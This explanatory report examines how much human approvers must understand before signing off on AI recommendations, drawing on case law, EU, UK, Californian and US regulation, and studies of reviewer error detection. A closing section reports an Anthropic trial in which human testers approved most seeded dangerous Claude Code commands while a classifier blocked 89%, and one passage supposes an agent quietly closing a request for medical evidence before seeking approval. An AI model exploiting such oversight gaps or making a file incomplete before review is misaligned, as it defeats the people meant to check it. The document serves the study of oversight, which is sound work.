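The Trans Union directors also pointed to everything they had learned in the four months after the vote. The court held that their later actions had not repaired the decision, and it judged the vote itself on the information the directors could reasonably have had at the time. Similarly, studying the file after a complaint arrives does not make an approver's earlier approval informed.

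*Van Gorkom* is a better guide to how directors make an informed decision than to what they will owe for an uninformed one. Mondaq's *Dow Chemical Decision* describes a later case in which the company's charter exempted directors from money damages for breaching the duty of care, so shareholders had to allege facts that showed bad faith. The insurer should therefore not tell its directors that they will personally pay damages if they skim a proposal.

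### How much detail is enough

The company cases give little guidance on which details matter, and an AI can supply thousands of them. The law on consent to medical treatment has a test for this. Nadine Montgomery, who was small and had diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. The chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth was 9 to 10%. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because, the obstetrician told the court, women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck. In the twelve minutes between the appearance of his head and his delivery, a completely or partly blocked umbilical cord deprived him of oxygen, and he was born with severe disabilities.

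Lords Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The obstetrician explained that she had kept quiet about the risk because it would have changed her patients' decisions, which was nearly enough to show that the risk was material.

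The insurer can adapt this test for approvers. A fact about a recommendation is material if a reasonable approver would probably consider it significant, or if the people preparing the recommendation know that this particular approver would. The photograph of new floorboards in the kitchen claim and the date of the bus driver's second operation are both material, but the version number of the language model usually isn't.

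Kerr and Reed also held that whether a risk is material depends on more than its probability. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the risk of grave injury to the baby, which was below 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death. The Supreme Court looked at the much larger risk of an obstetric emergency, which would be frightening and dangerous for the mother even if the baby survived unharmed. The insurer's board could make the same mistake over D by considering only the 1% chance that the market entry threatens the company's independence, without asking how likely the company is to lose its 40 million euros.

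Giving people more information does not solve the problem. According to Kerr and Reed, the aim is for the patient to understand, and a doctor does not fulfil the duty by bombarding her with technical information she cannot reasonably be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding her signature on a form. They answered the complaint that consultations are too short for this by saying that a legal duty is necessary so that even hurried doctors pause for the conversation.

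The Supreme Court later decided who chooses the alternatives that a patient hears about. The family of Neil McCulloch, who died in 2012, argued before the UK Supreme Court (2023) that whether a treatment is a reasonable alternative depends on the patient's circumstances and values, not just the doctor's view, but they lost. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that professional practice determines which treatments are reasonable, but a doctor cannot then mention only those he or she prefers. The insurer could adopt a similar rule for D. Its strategy staff would decide which markets are realistic, and the AI would have to present all of them, including those it ranked low.

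### Four understanding levels

The insurer now has what it needs to set an understanding level for each stakes level. Each level includes the ones before it.

| Level | What the approver must understand | What she should be able to answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rule, its purpose and its limits | What may the AI do without asking? When must it stop? |
| 2 | The effect and how to reverse it | What will change, and for whom? How would we undo it, and until when? |
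| 3 | The evidence and the likely errors | What is the best evidence against this? Which mistake is most likely here, and how would it show? |
| 4 | The reasons, alternatives and assumptions, with a second person testing her understanding | Why this and not the next best option? Which assumption would change the decision if it were false? |

"Unaided" means without reading from the AI's summary or asking the AI. The approver may look up a date or an amount in the file, since she doesn't need to memorize those, but she should not need the AI to tell her why the date matters.

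**A: refunds up to €100.** The insurer uses rule approval for refunds, so the approver is the manager who approves the rule, and nobody checks individual refunds before they go out. All she needs to know about an individual refund is that it falls within the limits: it is for a household policy and a listed type of event, the total for that event is no more than €100, and a person takes over if someone has been hurt.

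The manager needs to know more about the rule than about individual refunds, because the rule's stakes level is 3 and a misread clause could cost a million euros before anyone notices. Besides knowing the 100-euro limit, she should be able to say how the AI did on a sample of old refunds, which clause it is most likely to misread, and how the insurer would find out if it did.

**B. Software changes.** An engineer who approves one of the 40 daily changes should be able to say something like this: "From this afternoon, customers can enter an account number with spaces in it. The first 500 get the change at two o'clock. If payments start to fail, I restore the old version, which takes five minutes." She need not be able to explain every line of the code.

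An engineer approving a level 2 change doesn't have to read the code, because the insurer relies on the cap of 500 customers and the quick return to the old version to limit the damage. Many engineers would object that reading the code is how they find mistakes, and they remain free to read it. The engineer must still find out what the change will affect. The AI's description covers what the change is supposed to do, but she also has to know which other parts of the software use the same code. The description might leave out, for example, that the program that pays disability benefits uses it. If she can't say how to undo the change, it does not belong at level 2.

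**C: disability refusals.** At level 3, the most useful question is what evidence counts against the recommendation. Someone who has read only the AI's summary can usually repeat the evidence in favour, since the summary contains it. To answer the question in the bus driver's case, the handler must have found the surgeon's letters. She should also be able to say that the most likely mistake is relying on an out-of-date examination, and that a later hospital record would reveal it.

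The line between levels 3 and 4 is least satisfactory here. The handler does not have to know every choice the AI made, but the refusal could be wrong because of how the AI read "unable to work". The insurer can add the choices it already knows about to the list of likely errors for this kind of claim, and it would learn about most of them from its complaints department. A handler who had done everything level 3 requires could still miss a misreading that nobody had met before.

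**D: market entry.** Before the vote, every director should be able to say which countries the AI compared, why it ranked this one first, which competitor it left out, and what happens if the market grows more slowly than the assumed 6% a year. If the entry loses money whenever growth is below 4%, the decision depends mainly on whether the directors believe the market will grow at least that fast. They should also know what else the insurer could do with the 40 million euros.

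Directors can divide the details among themselves, with a former actuary reviewing the pricing and a lawyer studying the licence. But Middleton held that directors must still attend to matters outside their own field that would reasonably call for questions, so the lawyer cannot leave the growth assumption to the actuary. The second person who tests the directors' understanding should not have worked on the proposal or stand to gain from its success.

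### Relying on someone who does understand

People agree to surgery without knowing any pharmacology and board aircraft without knowing how planes fly, and nobody thinks them reckless. *Beyond Explainable AI* uses the example of patients to argue that people can benefit from an AI's verified outputs through established relationships of professional trust. In *Folkscience* (2003), the psychologist Frank Keil argued more generally that people understand the world in far less detail than they think, and that they manage partly because they can judge whom to rely on. It may therefore seem odd to expect a claims handler to know the evidence behind a refusal.

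The passenger relies on other people's understanding, which somebody has tested. Engineers understood the aircraft, an authority certified it, and examiners tested the pilot. The passenger's ignorance adds no danger because no one relies on her to inspect the engines. The handler is more like the inspector, because the claimant, the insurer and perhaps a court will take her approval to mean that a person checked the refusal. If the handler approves because the AI is reliable, and the insurer trusts the AI because she checks it, nobody has checked the bus driver's claim.

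The patient is also risking her own health, so Kerr and Reed accept that she can tell her doctor she would rather not hear about the risks. The handler cannot make that choice for the bus driver. Horsey makes a similar point about directors, who have to look at information "with a critical eye" because they act for other people.

Approvers can still rely on others, as every approver must. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on what its officers, employees or committees present to them. The same protection covers reliance on an outside expert if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence and the company selected the expert with reasonable care. *Van Gorkom* adds that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did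 not count as such a report because he was describing an agreement that he had not read.

The statute lists officers, employees, committees and persons. An AI is not obviously any of these, so a director who relied directly on its analysis might have to argue that the analysis was one of the company's records, or that the officer who presented it had adopted it as his own. In the second case, the officer would need to understand the analysis, or he would be in Van Gorkom's position. Courts have also applied the protection more narrowly than its wording suggests. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, an article by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, which disagrees with this trend, reports that the Court of Chancery has confined full protection to duty-of-care cases involving directors with no personal interest in the transaction.

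These conditions translate into questions that an approver should be able to answer about anything she has not understood for herself:

- Who or what does understand this point?
- How did somebody test that understanding, and on cases like this one?
- Does the source stand to gain from the answer?
- Was it answering the question that I have to decide?

The handler can rely on the examining doctor to know how surgeons repair a spine, as long as she knows whether he saw the driver in person, when he did so, and whether the insurer asked him about the driver's ability to drive a bus or to sit in a chair. A director can leave the calculation of reserves to the insurer's actuary. But if the AI assumed the 6% and she thinks it came from an economist, she is relying on an expert judgment that nobody made.

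The objection is most persuasive where tests show that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the handler. Her review might then add little, or make the results worse if she overturns correct refusals. The insurer could instead rely on the tests openly. Someone would approve the rule after studying the results, and the insurer would stop presenting the handler's click as a check on each case, so far as the law permits that for disability claims. *Beyond Explainable AI* cautions that generative AI lacks some of the pressures that correct human experts, such as other people's reactions when an error is exposed. Someone would therefore have to keep repeating the tests to catch errors that those pressures would otherwise correct. Other substitutes for an approver's own understanding also raise the question of what justifies relying on them.

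### Why feeling sure proves little

Experiments published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that the handler's own report of whether she has understood a refusal would be unreliable. Many approval screens ask for such a report, with a box that she ticks to confirm that she has read and understood the case.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes Rozenblit and Keil's method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, with each step causing the next. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Using several versions of this procedure, Rozenblit and Keil found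 that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have since found it in experts and in children.

People overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. If that carries over to approvals, an approver's confidence is a better guide at the lower levels than at the higher ones. An engineer who feels sure that she knows how to restore the old version of a program is probably right, because that is a procedure, but a director's confidence that he knows why the new market will grow is less reliable because it rests on a chain of causes. The devices tested, such as zips and can openers, are very different from insurance, though later studies have found the same illusion for public policies and mental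 disorders.

People may rate their own understanding lower after writing an explanation because the writing made them modest, not because their first rating was wrong. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, therefore had judges score the explanations too. They also tested whether power makes the illusion of understanding worse, which matters for any company that sends its hardest decisions to its most senior people. In the first of their three studies, 163 people, nearly all of them students, imagined either choosing a flatmate or urgently needing a room. The illusion appeared again across all three studies, which had 607 participants in total. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion. The results give no reason to think that senior people are exempt, though students who imagine choosing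 a flatmate may not behave like a board of directors.

AI may strengthen the illusion because its explanations read well. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after it explained itself, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their understanding of an AI's decisions higher when a language model had added a written explanation. They also trusted the AI more, and the feeling of understanding accounted for part of that increase. This study measured how well participants felt they understood, so it doesn't show whether the explanations taught them anything. An insurer that saw the same result in a survey of its handlers could not tell whether the explanations had improved their reviews or made them easier to persuade.

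Two other papers suggest how the feeling of understanding could mislead an approver. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe that they know what they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A handler might feel that she understands a refusal because she could press a button marked "explain". *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people mistake the feeling of understanding for the ability to intervene. Someone who has followed the AI's reasoning about a software change may assume that she could also stop it, without ever checking whether the old version is still there.

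People in the experiments became more realistic after they tried to explain, which suggests a partial remedy. Instead of having the handler tick a box, the insurer could ask her for the best evidence against a refusal before letting her approve it. This would take too long for a refund, and it would not be enough for a market entry because a director can write a fluent explanation that is wrong. Level 4 therefore needs the second person to question him. If she asks where the 6% came from and he says the market is growing strongly, he has only repeated the AI's summary. If he says that it is the average of the past five years and that growth last year was 2%, he knows which assumption the board has to argue about.

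## What laws and regulators require of human reviewers

The insurer can decide how much its reviewers must understand, but the law sets a minimum for some decisions. Most of these laws are recent, and they differ on what a human reviewer is for.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply or use certain systems to arrange for people to oversee those systems, and having a reviewer does not excuse a company from the rest of the Act. Data protection law, California's privacy regulations and American law on medical software instead put stricter rules on decisions that a machine makes more or less alone. An organisation can avoid those stricter rules by involving a person, so regulators have had to explain how much that person must do for the involvement to count.

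### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety laws already regulate. It can also qualify if its intended use falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice.

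The list classifies systems by area of use, so its classification can differ from a rating of harm. In private insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A formula that priced the insurer's disability policies would probably be covered. Refusing a disability claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing in the ordinary sense, so decision C may fall outside the high-risk class even though the insurer rates it at level 3. Refunds, software changes and market entry are not on the list.

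The insurer should still write down why it thinks so. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that routes insurance claims. It warns that few companies have an approved written decision on how they classify such systems.

The handler's approve button would not keep the system from being classified as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to that classification because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

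### What the Act asks of overseers

Article 14 binds the provider, which is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. Under paragraph 4 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers are "enabled", as appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally
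- stay aware that they may rely too readily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Most of the list concerns knowledge of the system rather than the case. Correct interpretation comes closest to requiring knowledge of the case, since the handler would have to notice that the line "claimant can perform sedentary work" involves a judgement call. But nothing on the list requires her to find the surgeon's letters. A provider can also meet the requirement by making it possible for the handler to understand, even if she never does.

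The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Financial institutions such as the insurer can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. If the insurer built a high-risk system itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

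Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. The provider must design oversight measures and tell the deployer about them, but in their reading nothing clearly obliges the deployer to carry them out. They find this hard to justify because the deployer is closest to what the system does in practice.

Their reading is open to dispute. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that deployers will implement those measures. The duty to follow the instructions for use also suggests this. A provider could reduce the doubt by writing exact instructions that the insurer could hardly treat as optional, for example that a handler must open every medical report before she can approve a refusal.

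Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this idea to an expert group that advised the Commission before it proposed the Act. The group wanted the intensity of oversight to depend on the application and its potential risk, and thought that intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision. A 2020 Commission white paper then described several forms of oversight, including human review before an output takes effect, review afterwards, and limits built into the system. Griesel and Matschak point out that the requirement can be relaxed only a little for the least risky systems it covers, because all of them are already classed as high-risk.

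The final Act kept the idea of built-in limits. According to *Recital 73*, the explanatory text on oversight reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should, where appropriate, build in constraints that the system cannot override. The insurer's €100 refund limit would be such a constraint if the payment software enforced it. Stating the limit only in the AI's instructions would not be enough, because the AI could misread or ignore it.

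### Two reviewers for biometric matches

Article 14(5) requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify and confirm it separately. If a stadium could lawfully use such a system, two employees would have to check a match before a guard turned a visitor away as a banned fan. EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone's detention.

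*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes two ways to use a second reviewer. In sequence, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel, both judge without knowing what the other thinks, which keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. The word "separately" in Article 14(5) seems closer to the parallel method, though the article does not say that the second person must be unaware of the first one's verdict.

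The insurer can use the parallel method at level 4, even though it does not identify anyone by their face. The person who tests a director's understanding of the market entry could write down her own view of the assumed 6% growth before hearing his.

### Agents and the stop button

Lawmakers wrote Article 14 before AI agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it naively assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and can halt or reverse what it does. Agents may act too fast and in too many places for people to do this. A stop button helps only if somebody has anticipated what should trigger it, and undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. Good oversight can also take enough resources to cancel the advantage of using an agent.

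Asking for approval in advance avoids part of the problem, because the bus driver's refusal is not sent until the handler approves it. But it does not cover what the agent did before asking. If the agent closed the request for the surgeon's report two weeks ago, the handler is approving a file that the agent has already made incomplete.

### Dates and penalties under the AI Act

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

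The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A disability pricing system that the insurer introduces in autumn 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Suppliers often replace the language models in these systems, so the insurer should ask a lawyer whether a replacement would count as a significant change.

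The European Parliament and Council also relaxed a general duty to train staff, which covers AI systems of every risk class. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons are that a strict obligation did not suit every company and burdened small ones.

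A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the Act's provisions on fines. The insurer, with 800 million euros in premiums, could be fined up to 24 million euros, nearly half its profit in a normal year. Providers that breach their own obligations face the same maximum.

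### Decisions without a person under the GDPR

For the bus driver, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably matters more than the AI Act, and it already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, as the refusal of a monthly benefit does. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give his own view and contest the decision.

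The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as health data. A solely automated decision that uses such data requires suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The bus driver's file consists largely of medical reports, so the insurer cannot drop the handler from decision C and rely on the AI's test results, however good they are, unless it has that consent or such a law applies.

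The handler also has to do enough for the decision not to count as solely automated. European data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that human oversight must be more than a token gesture. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she approves the refusal after reading only the AI's summary, the insurer risks having made a solely automated decision. The maximum fine for violating people's rights under the GDPR is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this insurer, the maximum is 32 million euros.

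### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which one company handled the automated part of a decision and another handled the human part. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA for information about how it had judged her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

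The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to conclude, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the applicant would have been less protected. The bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to tell her because it had made no decision.

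The judgment sets no rate of agreement above which a bank draws strongly on a score. It also concerns a score passed from one company to another, so it does not settle how courts would treat a recommendation that stays inside the insurer. But the insurer would be in a weak position if its handlers had approved 995 of the last 1,000 recommended refusals and none of them could explain why. Careful review of sound recommendations can produce the same approval rate, so the insurer would need evidence of what its handlers examined.

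The EDPS suggests that, as a precaution, an organisation whose reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is deciding by itself and arrange effective oversight on that basis. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so this is advice on good practice rather than a reading of Article 22.

### British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful.

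The Act makes it easier to automate significant decisions that involve no sensitive data, as long as the people affected receive information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. It keeps tight limits on automating significant decisions that use health data, so C would be hard to automate in Britain too.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had already set out what reviewers should do in its guidance on AI and data protection. They should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. They also need enough authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The handler who opens the surgeon's letters and asks what "unable to work" means in this policy is reviewing the recommendation in this way.

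California gives the most compact definition. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A technology substantially replaces people if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, a human reviewer must

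- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A business that already uses such technology for significant decisions has until 1 January 2027 to comply. If its reviewers do not meet the definition, it has to notify people before using the technology on them, explain on request how it was used, and in most cases let them opt out. A weak review therefore triggers these obligations but doesn't make the decision unlawful.

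### Medical software and the basis for its advice

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that its makers do not intend her to rely primarily on them. Software that does not meet this condition may be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and may have to clear before anyone can sell it.

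This comes closer to the understanding levels than Article 14 does, because the clinician must be able to see why the software recommends this treatment for this patient. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe in plain language the software's logic, underlying data and known limits. The agency is wary of urgent decisions, since a clinician in a hurry has little time to check the basis for the advice. An insurer that followed the same principle would have its claims system show the date of the medical examination next to the finding, with a link to the letters that contradict it.

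But the test applies to the software, not to how clinicians use it. A program does not become a medical device if a clinician who could have reviewed the basis for its recommendation never does. The exemption relies on clinicians' professional duties and on malpractice courts to make them review it.

### Guidance for banks and for AI agents

Bank regulators have long dealt with people who approve models instead of single cases. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance asking banks for "effective challenge" of their models. They defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's assumptions and limitations and get it changed, and said it requires the right incentives, competence and influence. Banks have to follow the regulators' current guidance, but the 2011 definition still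 describes well what approving a rule requires. The manager who approves the insurer's refund rule needs to understand its weak points and have the power to get it changed before it goes live.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations decide when an agent must wait for human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends training people to recognise common failures and auditing whether their oversight still works. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework, though a customer or a court might later ask why they did.

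### The rules compared

| Rule | What the reviewer must know or do | Does the demand rise with the stakes? | If this is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (providers) | Be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output and override it | Yes, with risk, autonomy and context | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Have competence, training, authority and support | Only through the measures that the provider specifies | The same maximum fine |
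| GDPR, Article 22, with guidelines | Have authority and competence, and consider all relevant data | At a threshold of significant effects, with stricter rules for health data | The decision counts as solely automated and may be unlawful |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Be meaningfully involved in the decision | At a similar threshold, with stricter rules for health data | The decision counts as solely automated and needs safeguards |
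| California's privacy regulations | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | At a threshold of significant decisions | Duties to notify, to explain and usually to offer an opt-out |
| US law on clinical software | Be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently | No scale within the test | The software may count as a medical device |
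| Singapore's framework for agents | Approve at set points and recognise common failures | Yes, with stakes and irreversibility | No penalty, because it is voluntary |

Canada's directive for federal departments is one of the rules that rise in steps, because it requires a person to make the final decision only at its two highest levels. Most of the laws in the table have a single threshold instead. Refusing a small loan and refusing a disability pension can both be "significant", and these definitions don't require the reviewer to understand more before approving the pension refusal.

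### Whether the rules require comprehension

An imaginary claims handler has twenty years of experience, good training and full authority to overrule the AI, but she approves the refusal of the bus driver's claim in ten seconds without opening any of the letters. If all of these rules cover the claim, the insurer has arguably met Article 26(2), because it chose a competent person. The provider has met Article 14 if its screen would have let her find the letters. European data protection authorities would object, because she did not consider all the relevant data. She would also fail the Californian definition, which requires her to review and analyse.

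The other handler spends half an hour on the file and opens every document. He notices that the examining doctor and the surgeon disagree, but he doesn't realize that one examined the driver before the second operation and the other after it. He is competent on paper, has authority, and has a log of every document he opened. The rules require conditions that make understanding possible, and the better ones also require the work that should produce it, but none requires anyone to check whether he understood what he read. A court might still find that his analysis was not good enough.

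Some duties do require someone in the organisation to understand the AI's role in a decision. Gardhouse and colleagues note that under the AI Act, people can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone at the deployer must be able to give that explanation, but it could be a person in the legal department who learns about the case only after the complaint.

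Lawmakers have a defensible reason for stopping there, because a regulator can inspect a job description or a training record, whereas comprehension is expensive to measure and easy to dispute. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. In practice, companies may not complete even a checklist. IAPP reports that many answer the question about human oversight with an organisational chart.

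### When authority and understanding are not enough

The EDPS paper contains cases in which people had the formal power to intervene but did not use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Its advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

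Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that reviewers who understand a system won't necessarily check its decisions carefully. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had declared and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to overrule the system, at least in theory, but management rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

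The EDPS therefore adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a study by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give reviewers a way to intervene, and reviewers must have the information to evaluate its decisions, real freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to prevent harm and not just to get through their cases. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Reviewers were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

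A comprehension requirement will not help the insurer if a handler's bonus depends on how many files she closes. She may know exactly why the AI's refusal is doubtful and still approve it. Overruling the AI must not take more time or explaining than agreeing with it, or she will have a reason to agree.

The EDPS's advice on training deals most directly with understanding. Reviewers should learn what the system can do, see examples of its failures and practise responding to them. Where there is no objectively right answer, they need criteria for a good decision. Disability claims handlers, for example, would look at old refusals in which the AI confused examination dates, and would have written guidance on what "unable to work" means. The EDPS also suggests that, if there is time, reviewers be asked for their own judgement before they see the AI's.

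### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that oversight requirements can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. They rest on the assumption that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence shows people mostly cannot. A requirement that reviewers cannot meet protects no one, and it lets an agency introduce a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a human has the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the human.

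The EDPS describes a similar case, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the recommendations. Without that assumption, the providers would have had to show that the recommendations were safe without a doctor's review. Like Green, the EDPS warns that relying on reviewers can lead organisations to neglect testing, and that reviewers should not become scapegoats for a badly designed system.

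Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The best reply to him is that lawmakers can accept his evidence without giving up on reviewers. If untested oversight gives false assurance, they can require organisations to test it. Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which the EDPS summarises, takes a similar approach. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let citizens take them to court because they do not assume that officials are competent and honest. Laux would design oversight without assuming this of reviewers either. Organisations would have to justify the system in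 detailed reports, rotate supervisors, involve several people in oversight, and publish the results of testing how well their oversight works. People affected by a decision could challenge it in court.

Reviewers can also catch circumstances that earlier tests of the algorithm left out. The bus driver's second operation may be one, and a handler who finds the letter about it can stop the refusal before the driver loses a month's income. Green could answer that this happens too rarely to justify the confidence people place in human review. The insurer can collect its own figures on how often it happens.

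The reply fails if a bad test result has no consequences. Suppose the insurer gives its handlers 100 old refusals that it knows to be wrong, and they stop only 30. If it keeps the same system and handlers and still tells claimants that a person checks every refusal, then Green is right about this insurer. The insurer can avoid this by deciding before the test how many wrong refusals the handlers must stop, and who will suspend the AI's recommendations if they stop fewer.

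## How often human reviewers catch errors

Green's argument depends on how many wrong refusals the insurer's handlers stop, which the insurer can measure. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer stops. To measure it, researchers need cases in which they know in advance which decisions are wrong, and few have had them. Most have instead counted how often people agree with an AI.

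### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before many of its actions, such as running a command on the user's computer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, which they did in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

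Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. This was a seeded error, a deliberately wrong but harmless test case placed among real ones. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic compared the testers with its classifier, a separate automated check that decides whether a command may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

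| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The software developer Simon Willison noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers would probably have caught few of those, since they refused only 6 of the 116. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands, but the trial did not test this.

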